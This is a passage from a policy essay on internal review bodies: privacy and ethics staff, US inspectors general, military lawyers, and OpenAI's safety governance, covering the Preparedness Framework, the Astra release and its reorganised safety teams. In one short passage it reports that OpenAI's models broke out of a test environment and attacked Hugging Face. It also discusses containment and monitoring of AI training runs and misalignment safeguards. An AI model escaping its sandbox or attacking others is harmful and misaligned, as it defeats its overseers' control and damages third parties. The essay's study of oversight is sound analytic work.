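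Waldman's privacy staff are the civilian counterpart of Luban's military lawyer. They can keep caring about privacy as long as they accept a definition of it that their employer finds acceptable. An interviewer would learn more by asking when they last argued that the company should abandon a profitable product, and what happened next, than by asking whether they value privacy. They would answer the second question with a confident and honest yes.

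The two accounts are partly about different people. Bamberger and Mulligan mostly describe what prominent officers were able to do, and Waldman describes what became of privacy by the time the product shipped. An officer can help set a strategy that the company's engineers never hear about. But the accounts also disagree about whether treating privacy as a business risk brings it into decisions or makes it meaningless. Interviews alone can't settle this. It would help to have records of what privacy staff recommended, which recommendations the company accepted, and how the recommendations changed over the years.

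Waldman's argument is about staff changing in the job, but a company could end up with the same kind of staff by hiring or promoting agreeable people while stubborn ones leave. To tell the difference, researchers would have to interview privacy officers when they start, after two or three years, and when they quit. The study would not be expensive, but someone outside the company would need to keep the answers.

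### Ethics staff at technology companies

Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed about 25 people with experience of AI ethics work in the technology industry. The interviews predate the state laws on advanced AI and most of the formal review procedures that the largest developers have since adopted, and ethics work in those years dealt more with unfair or harmful products than with catastrophic risk. They are still useful because, being from that earlier period, they show committed staff working with hardly any mandate.

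Ali and colleagues call AI ethics staff "ethics entrepreneurs". Their companies had published principles but largely left it to these staff to put them into practice, which required persuading product teams to cooperate. The companies' policies, daily practice and results did not match one another, much as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted.

Product launches were one obstacle. Teams organised their work around a release date, and an ethics worker who raised a problem late was asking them to miss it. Another obstacle was that companies rewarded teams for improving metrics such as user engagement, while prevented harms are hard to measure. An ethics worker could spend months preventing a harm and have no measurable result to present at the annual review.

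Reorganisation was the obstacle most relevant to whether a constituency survived. Technology companies often reshuffle their teams, and each time the ethics staff lost contacts and knowledge they had built up slowly. An engineer who had learned to call them early might move elsewhere, and they would have to start again with someone new. A constituency that exists mainly as personal relationships can therefore disappear through ordinary management, even if no executive is hostile to it or decides to close it.

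Ali and colleagues found that individuals took on considerable personal risk when they raised ethical problems, and that the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. Because no procedure required employees to object, each objection looked like a personal choice to be difficult, and a product manager could reasonably ask why this particular employee was holding up the launch.

These interviews suggest that technology companies lacked a rule requiring product teams to stop and listen to ethics staff more than they lacked people who cared. People took the jobs, and some pressed their case even when it hurt them. Most probably held their convictions before they joined. A mandate might therefore do more to protect a constituency than to create one, by making it a routine part of the job to press a case that now takes personal courage.

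## Government review offices when leaders turned against them

Few of the lawyers, compliance officers and ethics staff whom researchers have interviewed worked for leaders who openly wanted less review. Many reviewers in the US government have worked for such leaders since January 2025. Most of these reviewers' mandates are in statutes that only Congress can repeal, but an agency can keep a review office open and replace everyone in it, or ignore the office's legal duties without repealing them. Reviewers who lose their jobs may continue to advocate the norm of review after they leave. The office, its staff, its written rules and the norm among its former staff can therefore each outlast the others.

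### The civil rights office at Homeland Security

Congress often wants an agency to respect a value that gets in the way of its main work. For example, it wants border agents to catch smugglers without violating travellers' rights. One solution is to put a small office inside the agency to advocate for the neglected value. *Offices of Goodness* (Schlanger, 2014) sets out a theory of such offices. Its main example is the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Schlanger ran in 2010 and 2011. The office's staff could advise the border and immigration agencies but couldn't give them orders.

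The working-paper version, *Offices of Goodness* (2013), lists what the staff of such an office can do instead: sit on working groups, comment on documents before release, train employees, review programmes, investigate complaints, meet community groups and report to Congress. Adrian Vermeule, a law professor who reviewed the paper for Jotwell, was struck by how much staff could achieve by taking part in discussions. Busy officials often neglect rights because nobody in the room has thought about them, and one person who raises the subject can change that. Officials may also make concessions so that the office doesn't alert Congress or the press. But Vermeule thought these offices might be helpless against leaders who abuse rights deliberately.

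When review staff object too often, managers stop inviting them to meetings, but staff who agree with managers to keep being invited may start to think like them. Schlanger argues that the staff's influence and commitment both depend on reinforcement from outside the office, which can come from Congress, the White House, courts, campaign groups or other agencies.

*Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (Sinnar, 2015) gives a less favourable history of the same office, based on interviews with more than forty officials, congressional staff and public interest lawyers. Some former staff thought Schlanger was too reluctant to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to settle disputes, so the office lost whenever a border or immigration agency ignored it. One said the office had "zero influence" in most of the areas it worked on.

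Civil liberties groups wanted border agents to have a specific reason for suspicion before searching a traveller's laptop or phone, but the office sided with the border agency. It reported that such a rule could be "operationally harmful" without any benefit to civil rights, and cited the agency's "success stories", apparently without checking them. The agency did agree to record its reasons for each search, and Schlanger has defended the office's recommendations. Sinnar also found that some of the office's meetings with Muslim and Arab communities, meant to address their concerns about rights, had come to serve the department's counterterrorism work. Staff could have believed in those meetings and worked hard at them while the office's purpose changed.

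The office gained its most significant role in national security through a political accident. In 2009 it objected on civil liberties grounds to an intelligence bulletin about right-wing extremism, but DHS issued the bulletin anyway. DHS told the office to check the department's intelligence reports for threats to free speech only after Republicans in Congress heard about the bulletin and were furious. The staff went on to review thousands of reports.

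In March 2025 DHS sent dismissal notices to the office's entire staff and to two smaller offices that helped members of the public with immigration problems, affecting about 300 people in all. A spokeswoman said the offices often acted as "internal adversaries that slow down operations". In *What's Behind DHS's Abuses*, Schlanger replied that Congress had created the office to slow down operations that threatened civil rights. The article also says that during the first Trump administration, the office's staff raised the alarm, first inside the government and then outside it, when officials separated migrant families without recording who belonged to whom. Raising concerns outside the government is risky for a government employee, so this is fairly good evidence on the cost test, although it comes from a former head of the office.

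The written rules were unusually strong. A 2007 law required DHS to give the head of the office enough staff and information, and to include that person when it considered new policies. Congress had often given the office more money than DHS requested. But the administration pointed out that the statutes refer to an "Officer" for civil rights, not an office, a reading that would let the department comply by employing one person. Advocacy groups sued, and DHS told the court that the office still existed and would perform its statutory duties. The office has since operated with a small fraction of its former staff.

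Schlanger had warned that DHS might prefer new employees with no career commitment to civil rights and might place them under the department's general counsel, who could then try to keep their advice from Congress. If DHS does this, it will have reversed the selection that produced the original staff, without having to repeal anything.

### Inspectors general

Sinnar classes the civil rights office as an "internal advisor", which tries to shape policy from within, and inspectors general as "external reviewers", who investigate programmes and can publish the results. Inspectors general can generally testify to Congress without first clearing their testimony with the White House, so they can create political trouble for an agency that has ignored its own advisers. Sinnar thinks this gives them a better chance of changing policy.

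The inspector general of the Department of Justice (DOJ), whose auditors later exposed the failures of the FBI's Woods Procedures, showed that an internal review office could expose abuses and help correct them. In 2003 the office reported that after the September 11 attacks, federal officials had indiscriminately labelled hundreds of mostly Muslim immigrants as terrorism suspects and held many of them in harsh conditions. Some guards had physically abused detainees. The reports led to discipline for guards and helped some detainees obtain compensation. Later reports found that the FBI had obtained telephone records by citing emergencies that didn't exist, and the FBI stopped the practice.

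Other inspectors general had similar powers but used them much less for this purpose. Sinnar counted how often the American Civil Liberties Union's press releases on national security mentioned each inspector general from 2001 to 2011. The DOJ's appeared 94 times and the CIA's 18, but the DHS's only 4 and the Pentagon's 2. Even after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the Pentagon's inspector general didn't list the treatment of detainees among the department's main challenges.

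Sinnar attributes much of the difference to Glenn Fine, the DOJ inspector general from 2001 to 2011. Congress had told Fine's office to receive civil liberties complaints, but Fine chose to investigate far more broadly. He expanded a special investigations unit from five people to thirty, and the new members included former prosecutors and civil rights lawyers. Two former inspectors general at other agencies told Sinnar they had hired nobody with a human rights background. This looks like selection by a committed leader, helped by the unit and the reputation for independence he inherited from his predecessor.

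After Fine left, the post stayed vacant for a year. In the next inspector general's first two years, the office completed only three reviews that it counted towards its civil liberties mandate. The office blamed the FBI for withholding documents, and that may well be the reason, but the number would also have dropped if much of the drive for these reviews had come from Fine.

Sinnar's *Protecting Rights from Within* compared five inspector general investigations at four agencies and found that they varied greatly in independence and rigour. The stronger ones exposed illegal conduct that no court had examined. Even then, most victims got no remedy, senior officials suffered no consequences, and agencies kept most of their discretion. Inspectors general depend on others to act on what they find. *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General* explains that their power comes largely from publishing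 reports, attracting bad press for an agency and provoking Congress.

#### From 1978 to the mass removal

The Inspector General Act of 1978 let a president remove inspectors general at any time, as long as he told Congress why. Ronald Reagan removed all of them when he took office in January 1981, saying he wanted his own people, and rehired some after members of both parties complained. The removals were not retaliation for a particular report, but they established that a new president might treat the posts as his to fill, which the act was meant to prevent.

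The removals in 2020 were more personal. In April President Trump removed Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, who had told Congress about the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Congress by then required 30 days' notice, but Trump put Atkinson on leave immediately, so the notice period gave him no more time in the job. A few days later Trump replaced Fine, who had become the Pentagon's acting inspector general and was about to oversee the government's pandemic spending. Fine resigned from the government soon afterwards. In 2022 Congress required presidents to give detailed reasons specific to each removal and limited their power to put inspectors general on leave.

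On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general by email without giving Congress the notice or reasons the law required. Mark Zaid, a whistleblower lawyer, noted in an article summarised by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL) that Trump had appointed many of them himself in his first term. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate anyone, partly because Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later.

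The offices kept most of their staff and continued to publish audits. Trump filled some of the vacancies with his own appointees, and the inspectors general elected one of them, Cheryl Mason of the Department of Veterans Affairs, to lead their joint council. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* calls the belief that Trump has brought the inspectors general under control "largely, but not entirely, correct" and blames Congress for much of this.

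The Pentagon inspector general's office was an exception, because its career staff still opened uncomfortable inquiries after a change at the top. In December 2025 the office, under an acting head, published a report critical of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for using the messaging app Signal to discuss a planned attack. *Command and Consequence* (Russell, 2026) cites a May 2026 Associated Press report that the office would evaluate the military's strikes on suspected drug boats.

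Joseph Cuffari, the DHS inspector general, was one of those Trump left in place. About a year later, he told Congress that DHS had "systematically obstructed" his office's work. Public Citizen reports that the department had denied or revoked the office's access to at least eight databases, and that one of the obstructed cases was a criminal investigation. An agency can make a reviewer ineffective without dismissing anyone, and few outsiders would have known about the obstruction if Cuffari had not complained.

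### Military lawyers after the 2003 objections

The military lawyers who objected to the Pentagon's interrogation policy in 2003 lost the argument but kept their jobs. The department mostly bypassed them. Alberto Mora, the Navy's civilian general counsel, also objected. He believed the working group had abandoned its report, but learned more than a year later that it had finished the report without telling him.

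The lawyers had more success once outsiders knew what they had written. Photographs from Abu Ghraib became public in spring 2004. That autumn Congress barred defence officials from interfering with the independent advice of the services' top uniformed lawyers, partly because the Air Force's civilian leaders had tried to put its lawyers under their own general counsel. The Pentagon withdrew the working group's report in March 2005. In July Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican and a reserve Air Force lawyer, had the memos put in the public record. By the end of the year Congress had passed Senator John McCain's ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of detainees. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that a basic part of the Geneva Conventions did protect these prisoners.

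The 2003 memos were only part of the cause, but they gave senators who already had doubts useful proof that the military's own lawyers had shared those doubts before the scandal. Without the photographs, the memos might have stayed in a file.

Objecting did not end careers either. Jack Rives, who wrote the Air Force's memos as its second most senior lawyer, became its top lawyer in 2006 and later received a third star. That is good for the norm, but the lawyers risked much less than their successors would in 2025, so the episode is weaker evidence about whether people will defend the norm at personal risk.

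### The military lawyers since 2025

On 21 February 2025, Hegseth announced that he was replacing the services' top lawyers. Sources differ on whether he dismissed two or three. The Navy's top lawyer, Vice Admiral Christopher French, had asked to retire two months earlier, but the administration had planned to replace French anyway, according to *For first time since 1878, Navy taps Marine as top uniformed lawyer*. Hegseth said he didn't want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief".

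The replacements took time. In June the administration nominated a Marine, David Bligh, for the Navy post. The Congressional Record (2025) lists the Army nominee as Major General Bobby Christine, a National Guard officer whom Trump had earlier made a federal prosecutor in Georgia. The Air Force went without a permanent top lawyer for much longer. Defense One's *Hegseth fired the Air Force's top lawyer* (2025) reported that Major General Rebecca Vernon left after eight months as acting head, when the administration still hadn't nominated anyone.

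Replacing three people affects lawyers far below them. Dickinson's interviewees could appeal through their separate chain of command, but that route is much less useful if the lawyer at the top owes the job to a secretary who has just dismissed someone for being a roadblock. An executive order from the same month added another constraint because, as Lawfare describes it, the order makes the president's or the attorney general's reading of the law final for everyone in the executive branch.

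#### The boat strikes

In September 2025 the U.S. military began destroying boats in the Caribbean, and later in the Pacific, that the administration said were carrying drugs. The administration claims the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. Many legal experts reject this claim and consider the people on board criminal suspects, whom the military may not simply kill.

At least one senior military lawyer appears to have warned in advance that the strikes would be unlawful. Colonel Paul Meagher, the top lawyer at the command responsible for the region, gave that warning in August, according to an NBC News report summarised by Common Dreams. The Independent's *Top military lawyer raised concerns about Trump's 'drug boat' strikes* reports that he was concerned they could amount to extrajudicial killings. DOJ's Office of Legal Counsel, which had approved the interrogation methods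 in 2003, overruled him in a secret opinion. The Pentagon's chief spokesman denies that any lawyer there or at the command raised legal objections, according to Particle.news's *DOJ Overruled SOUTHCOM JAG on Boat Strike Legality as Pentagon Denies Objections*. The accounts of the warning come from unnamed sources, and no memo comparable to Rear Admiral Lohr's has become public.

Two men survived the initial attack on 2 September, the first day of strikes, and climbed onto the overturned hull. The Intercept (2025) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley spent about 45 minutes seeking advice from Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, the senior lawyer on his staff, on whether the military could legally attack them again. The military then attacked again, killing both men. How Hamaguchi answered was not publicly known when The Intercept published its account. The review procedure evidently still operated, since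 a commander stopped to ask a lawyer, but the consultation doesn't show whether the lawyer objected.

Two former government lawyers wrote in Just Security that the commander for the region, Admiral Alvin Holsey, left his post early, reportedly after questioning the legality of the strikes. If he did question it, the norm had some support among line managers too. A four-star commander's objection should be harder to dismiss than a lawyer's, but the strikes continued after he left.

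#### Reviewing the reviewers

The number of uniformed lawyers has risen slightly in the Air Force and Navy. According to Defense One's *Hegseth orders 'ruthless' review of JAGs* (2026), the Air Force had 1,236 in late 2025, nine more than a year before, and the Navy had about 1,030, also a slight increase. Civilian employees of the Navy's legal corps fell from some 700 to about 550. The article also reports that the administration approved lending more than 600 uniformed lawyers to DOJ as temporary immigration judges and sent dozens of others to work as federal prosecutors in Minneapolis and other cities.

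Military lawyers on loan as immigration judges can't advise commanders. They also have less freedom than their civilian colleagues. Former military lawyers told the ABA Journal that a civilian judge who feels under pressure can resign, but a military lawyer who disobeys an order may face punishment. In June 2026, Republican lawmakers removed from a defence bill a provision limiting such loans (Novelly, 2026, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*). The Senate was meanwhile considering a proposal for an official investigation of the loans (Ioanes, 2026, *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*).

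In March 2026, during a war with Iran, Hegseth ordered the military services to review how they divide work between uniformed lawyers and the civilian general counsels, who are political appointees. The order is milder than his video announcing a "ruthless, no-excuses review". The Pentagon's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026) leaves the law of war, military operations and military justice with the uniformed lawyers. It gives contracts, property and most litigation to the civilians, and requires any changes to preserve the uniformed lawyers' statutory independence.

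Aaron Brynildson, a former judge advocate who teaches law, told Defense One that clearer lines between the two groups would help, and he hoped the services would move military lawyers closer to commanders. Sean Timmons, a lawyer quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026), thought the aim was "to thin out the ranks considerably". The order could free military lawyers for their most important work, or it could give political appointees a chance to decide who stays.

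Oversight from outside the Pentagon has weakened. Congress had created an independent panel of thirteen experts to assess military justice and report to congressional committees. Just Security's *The Armed Forces Need the Military Justice Review Panel* reports that the Pentagon ordered the panel to stop work in March 2025, reassigned most of its staff and told the members their service had ended, less than halfway through their eight-year terms. The panel submitted a final report anyway and warned Congress about what had happened. In May 2026 Hegseth announced a replacement under the Pentagon's general counsel. It will report to him, according to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026). His memo says the new review is "not about diminishing the essential role" of the lawyers, according to Defense One (2026).

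That review had apparently made little progress by the autumn. Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026), an automated analysis of an official news story of 4 November, shows that the department was still describing a review of the military legal system as forthcoming.

Congress has given the military's top lawyers one new protection. Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* (2025) describes a clause in the annual defence bill, enacted that December, that requires the defence secretary to notify Congress and give a reason soon after dismissing one of them. The inspectors general were dismissed despite a stronger version of this rule, which required notice in advance.

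#### Objecting from outside

The February dismissals led former military lawyers to form the Former JAGs Working Group, which has more than thirty members and no budget, according to the ABA Journal. The group has published memos on the boat strikes, the war with Iran and the use of troops in American cities, and its members agree on a position before it publishes. Several members also joined a court brief against lending military lawyers as prosecutors. Steven Lepper, a founder and retired major general, was once the Air Force's second most senior lawyer.

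This group is no longer a safety constituency under the definition used for reviewers inside an organisation, because its members have left. But it is strong evidence that at least some of them held the norm for its own sake, since they have no department to enlarge and no promotion to win. Retired officers also have reason to think they could be punished for speaking out. Hegseth formally censured Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, after Kelly reminded troops in a video that they could refuse unlawful orders. Some members of the group stay anonymous.

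However, these thirty people are a tiny share of all former military lawyers, and they chose to join the group. Others may support Hegseth or have no strong opinion. The group shows that the norm survived among some former staff, but not how common it is.

### Did the reviewers matter?

The record differs most between the two episodes involving the same profession.

| Case | Office | People | Written rules | Norm among former staff |
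|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military lawyers after 2003 | Kept | Kept, and one objector promoted | Strengthened | Visible in public testimony by retired lawyers |
| Military lawyers since 2025 | Kept | Leaders replaced, most others still there | In force, with a weak new rule on dismissals | Strong in an organised minority |
| Inspectors general since 2025 | Kept | About seventeen removed, most staff still there | In force, but broken without an effective remedy | Some, though suing for a job is ambiguous evidence |
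| DHS civil rights office since 2025 | Kept in name, much smaller | Nearly all dismissed | In force, but narrowly read | Visible mainly in its former head |

Leaders may have dismissed these people because they were effective. Leaders have little reason to remove a harmless reviewer, and an impatient manager might see effective reviewers as "roadblocks" and "internal adversaries". Atkinson's removal in 2020 fits this reading well, since it followed a specific act that had damaged the president.

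The 2025 dismissals fit it less well because they came so early. Trump removed the inspectors general four days after returning to office, and Hegseth dismissed the lawyers less than a month after becoming secretary. Most of these people had not yet had much chance to obstruct either man, so their dismissals are better evidence of what the new leaders expected from such offices than of anything the individuals had done. The leaders may have based that expectation on experience, as the DHS staff's conduct over family separation suggests. They may also have wanted to show supporters that they were taking charge, or to warn everyone who remained. The serving Army lawyer's remark to CNN that no colleague wanted to "get noticed" suggests that those who remained took the dismissals as a warning.

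The evidence better supports the other reading, that the dismissals show how little protection the reviewers had. Their legal protections mostly required leaders to follow a procedure, such as giving notice or stating a reason. Leaders ignored a requirement when they dismissed the inspectors general, and the court's ruling eight months later changed little.

Both readings can be true, because a reviewer can be influential and easy to remove. Comparing 2003 with 2025 suggests that ease of removal mattered more for the outcome. In both cases senior military lawyers reportedly warned that a planned operation was unlawful, and the same DOJ office overruled them. But in 2003 leaders ignored the lawyers without dismissing them, and the lawyers later gained allies in the Senate from the president's own party, as well as a majority on the Supreme Court. There is no sign that they cared more than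 the lawyers of 2025.

It is still early for the later group. Almost three years passed between the 2003 memos and McCain's ban, but as of December 2026, only sixteen months have passed since Meagher's reported warning. A leaked memo or a critical report from the Pentagon's inspector general could still give Congress the kind of evidence the 2003 memos provided.

Former staff can't easily supply it themselves, because they lost access to information when they left. In one memo, the working group unanimously called the orders behind the boat strikes "war crimes, murder or both", but qualified this with "if true" because its members knew of the orders from the news. Military lawyers who have read the orders are still in uniform, and they answer to the officials who replaced their superiors.

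## What AI companies' review bodies do and what became of them

Congress created the inspectors general and gave the top military lawyers their statutory independence, and only Congress can undo either. AI developers first set up their review bodies under company policy. Newer laws have added some duties, but most require a developer to publish how it handles risk, and few require it to employ anyone to question its decisions.

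### Documents and jobs

California's SB 53 has applied to the largest developers since January 2026. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The framework has to describe the company's internal governance, but the company chooses the form of that governance, so a developer could comply without a review board or an internal auditor.

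The law does more for reviewers once a company has hired them. Its whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which closely describes review staff. A company may not punish them for telling the authorities about a serious danger to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and pass its reports to their officers and directors every quarter. These rules make objecting less risky, though managers can still leave a reviewer out of meetings, as some commanders did with their lawyers.

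New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require published frameworks. It will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits will create jobs outside the developers. The pollution experiment in Gujarat suggests that the accuracy of the audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

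The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers staffing more directly. Signing it is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to decide who oversees serious risks at board level, who manages them day to day, who monitors that work, and who checks that it is adequate (a head of internal audit, for example). The executive who monitors the work must not also run research or product development. Companies must give all of these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

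The same companies agree to promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of one include staff who feel able to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. This commitment comes closer to requiring a safety constituency than any of the American laws. If companies published the surveys, they would be useful evidence on the cost test, because they show whether employees expect to suffer for objecting. But a commitment to culture is even harder to enforce than the risk committees that Dodd-Frank required of banks. Meta declined to sign the code.

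OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet these duties in both California and the EU, and in one respect the law has widened the company's promises. The new document covers any single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

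The new document contains less about staff. It makes two OpenAI companies, one American and one Irish, responsible for compliance, puts the legal department in charge of updates and commits OpenAI to a yearly assessment. It doesn't mention a chief risk officer or a head of internal audit, but it is a public summary of a European filing that may name them. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can rewrite, for details of how the company decides whether to release a model.

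In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), outside researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, including governance criteria such as internal audit and risk culture. Overall scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would still have reached only 52 per cent. But a mark for risk culture reflects what a company has written about its culture, much as the Cleveland researchers' count of the word "risk" reflected what banks wrote to shareholders. A company with a stubborn and respected review board could score badly if its framework didn't describe the board.

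### A release decision at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Under the Preparedness Framework, staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can ask for deeper testing before it decides whether the model has crossed the "High" danger threshold or the more serious "Critical" one.

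If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk, so it is fairly close to a safety case. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse the decision.

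The group's members don't have much protection. OpenAI's leadership appoints them and their chair for one-year terms, so it can let a troublesome member's term expire instead of dismissing them. Leadership can also decide without the group, which, in the framework's wording, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group also commits to making its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That aim is sensible, but it means reviewers must consider the launch team's convenience, as the complaint handlers in Edelman's interviews did with their employers.

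Rotation could help the group by spreading experience of review through the company. Kalev and Dobbin's research suggests that supporters in many departments are more useful than specialists in one. Employees can also request a summary of the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material, so an executive who overrules the group has to consider that colleagues may find out. This is a weak internal version of the publicity that inspectors general rely on.

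The board committee is further from the launch team and has some outside backing. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorney general of Delaware that the committee could halt a release. Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as a former OpenAI employee who founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, and then advised the US government's AI standards centre. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, says he is a director of the foundation but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment is a clear case of selection, since he had worked on AI safety for years before he joined the committee.

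#### Astra

The procedure's hardest case came in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

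OpenAI's measures were expensive, though they stopped short of a complete halt. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold. Some Astra training continued under tighter security, but many other Astra workloads stayed paused until they could meet the same standard. New monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

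The monitoring also made pausing the default response to alerts of the highest priority. The safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that such an alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Reviewers normally have to make the case for stopping, so a default like this could help them even when they have little rank.

OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model, on 3 September with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

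These decisions are good evidence that safety concerns can change what OpenAI does, but poor evidence of a safety constituency, because the August post doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group. The group may have pushed for the pause, or it may have agreed to something executives already wanted after a public embarrassment, which would have taken no courage.

#### A dispute over wording

An earlier OpenAI release, GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, went less well. It was the first model the company classed as High for cybersecurity, a rating that should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group The Midas Project, Gallagher says OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet its framework's standard.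 OpenAI said the framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own over long periods.

The critics seem to have the better reading. The framework mentions long-range autonomy when it explains the danger, but the safeguard for large-scale use inside the company does not depend on it. Still, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, and no independent body could settle the question before the launch. The employers Edelman studied, by contrast, needed a judge to accept their idea of compliance.

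### The Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face (summarised in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Senior staff in existing teams took over its responsibilities, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. The company described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing, and nobody appears to have lost their job.

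OpenAI denied the central claim of the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper has not withdrawn the report.

Constantin points out that both accounts could describe the same arrangement, and the disagreement may be mostly about whether it still counts as a team. Constantin worries that no single team now has the whole picture. By OpenAI's account, Jain has the whole picture, but a head of safety has many other responsibilities, and three specialists who share a boss are different from a group that meets every day to argue about catastrophic risk.

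The law did not protect the team. OpenAI's document for California and the EU lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, but the spokesperson's statement doesn't mention anyone in that post. If OpenAI has abolished the post, it would at most have to revise the document and, if the change is material, publish its reasons within 30 days. In 2024, before it had such a document, OpenAI dissolved two other safety teams, one working on the control of superhuman AI and the other on the company's readiness for advanced AI.

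In 2026 OpenAI also merged safety and research under Mia Glaese, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. This may affect reviewers more than the team's name does. Glaese is now Vice President of Research and Safety and reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Johannes Heidecke, who had led the safety systems group, was due to leave at the end of July. Chen wrote in a memo that demands on safety were growing because the company was training models faster and releasing them sooner.

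This arrangement could help OpenAI's safety staff hear about plans early, as Dickinson's military lawyers did by working closely with commanders. But those lawyers could also appeal to a separate chain of command, whereas OpenAI's safety staff now appeal to the executive in charge of research. The arrangement also appears to conflict with the European code's rule that whoever monitors risk must not run research, although OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer.

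The record therefore supports only a partial answer on the survival test. The work and most of the people seem to have survived the reorganisation. To tell whether they still press their case as hard, we would need to compare their recommendations to the Safety Advisory Group from before and after July, which OpenAI has little reason to publish.

### Vetoes and appraisals

Two months after the reorganisation, OpenAI proposed a much stronger procedure. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

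*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety of a training run. The training team first argues that its run is safe, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. Another employee then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

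The veto is a large change from the Safety Advisory Group's lack of a "filibuster". It resembles the table tennis paddles that Jones described in Baghdad, where the speed of decisions shows that a unanimity rule doesn't guarantee much thought. Only one of the three named veto holders, the head of safety, has safety as a main job. If the reporting lines from earlier in the year still hold, a head of safety who vetoes a run blocks a superior's work.

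The dissent report may turn out to be the more useful idea because it requires somebody to object. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had no procedure that called for objections. But the report is little evidence of its writer's views, since a person can write an excellent dissent on assignment without believing it. What the writers do when the training team gives a weak reply would be better evidence on the norm test.

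The guidelines would also make line managers accountable. The senior leaders responsible for a training run would answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance appraisals. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) includes the heads and vice-presidents of research among those leaders, so the same person might both answer for a run and be able to veto it. Making line managers responsible should reduce the moral licensing that Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suspected in banks, because a training lead could no longer assume that safety was somebody else's job. But grading managers on diversity had mixed results in Kalev and colleagues' study, and a training lead whose bonus depends on a clean safety record has a reason not to look for problems.

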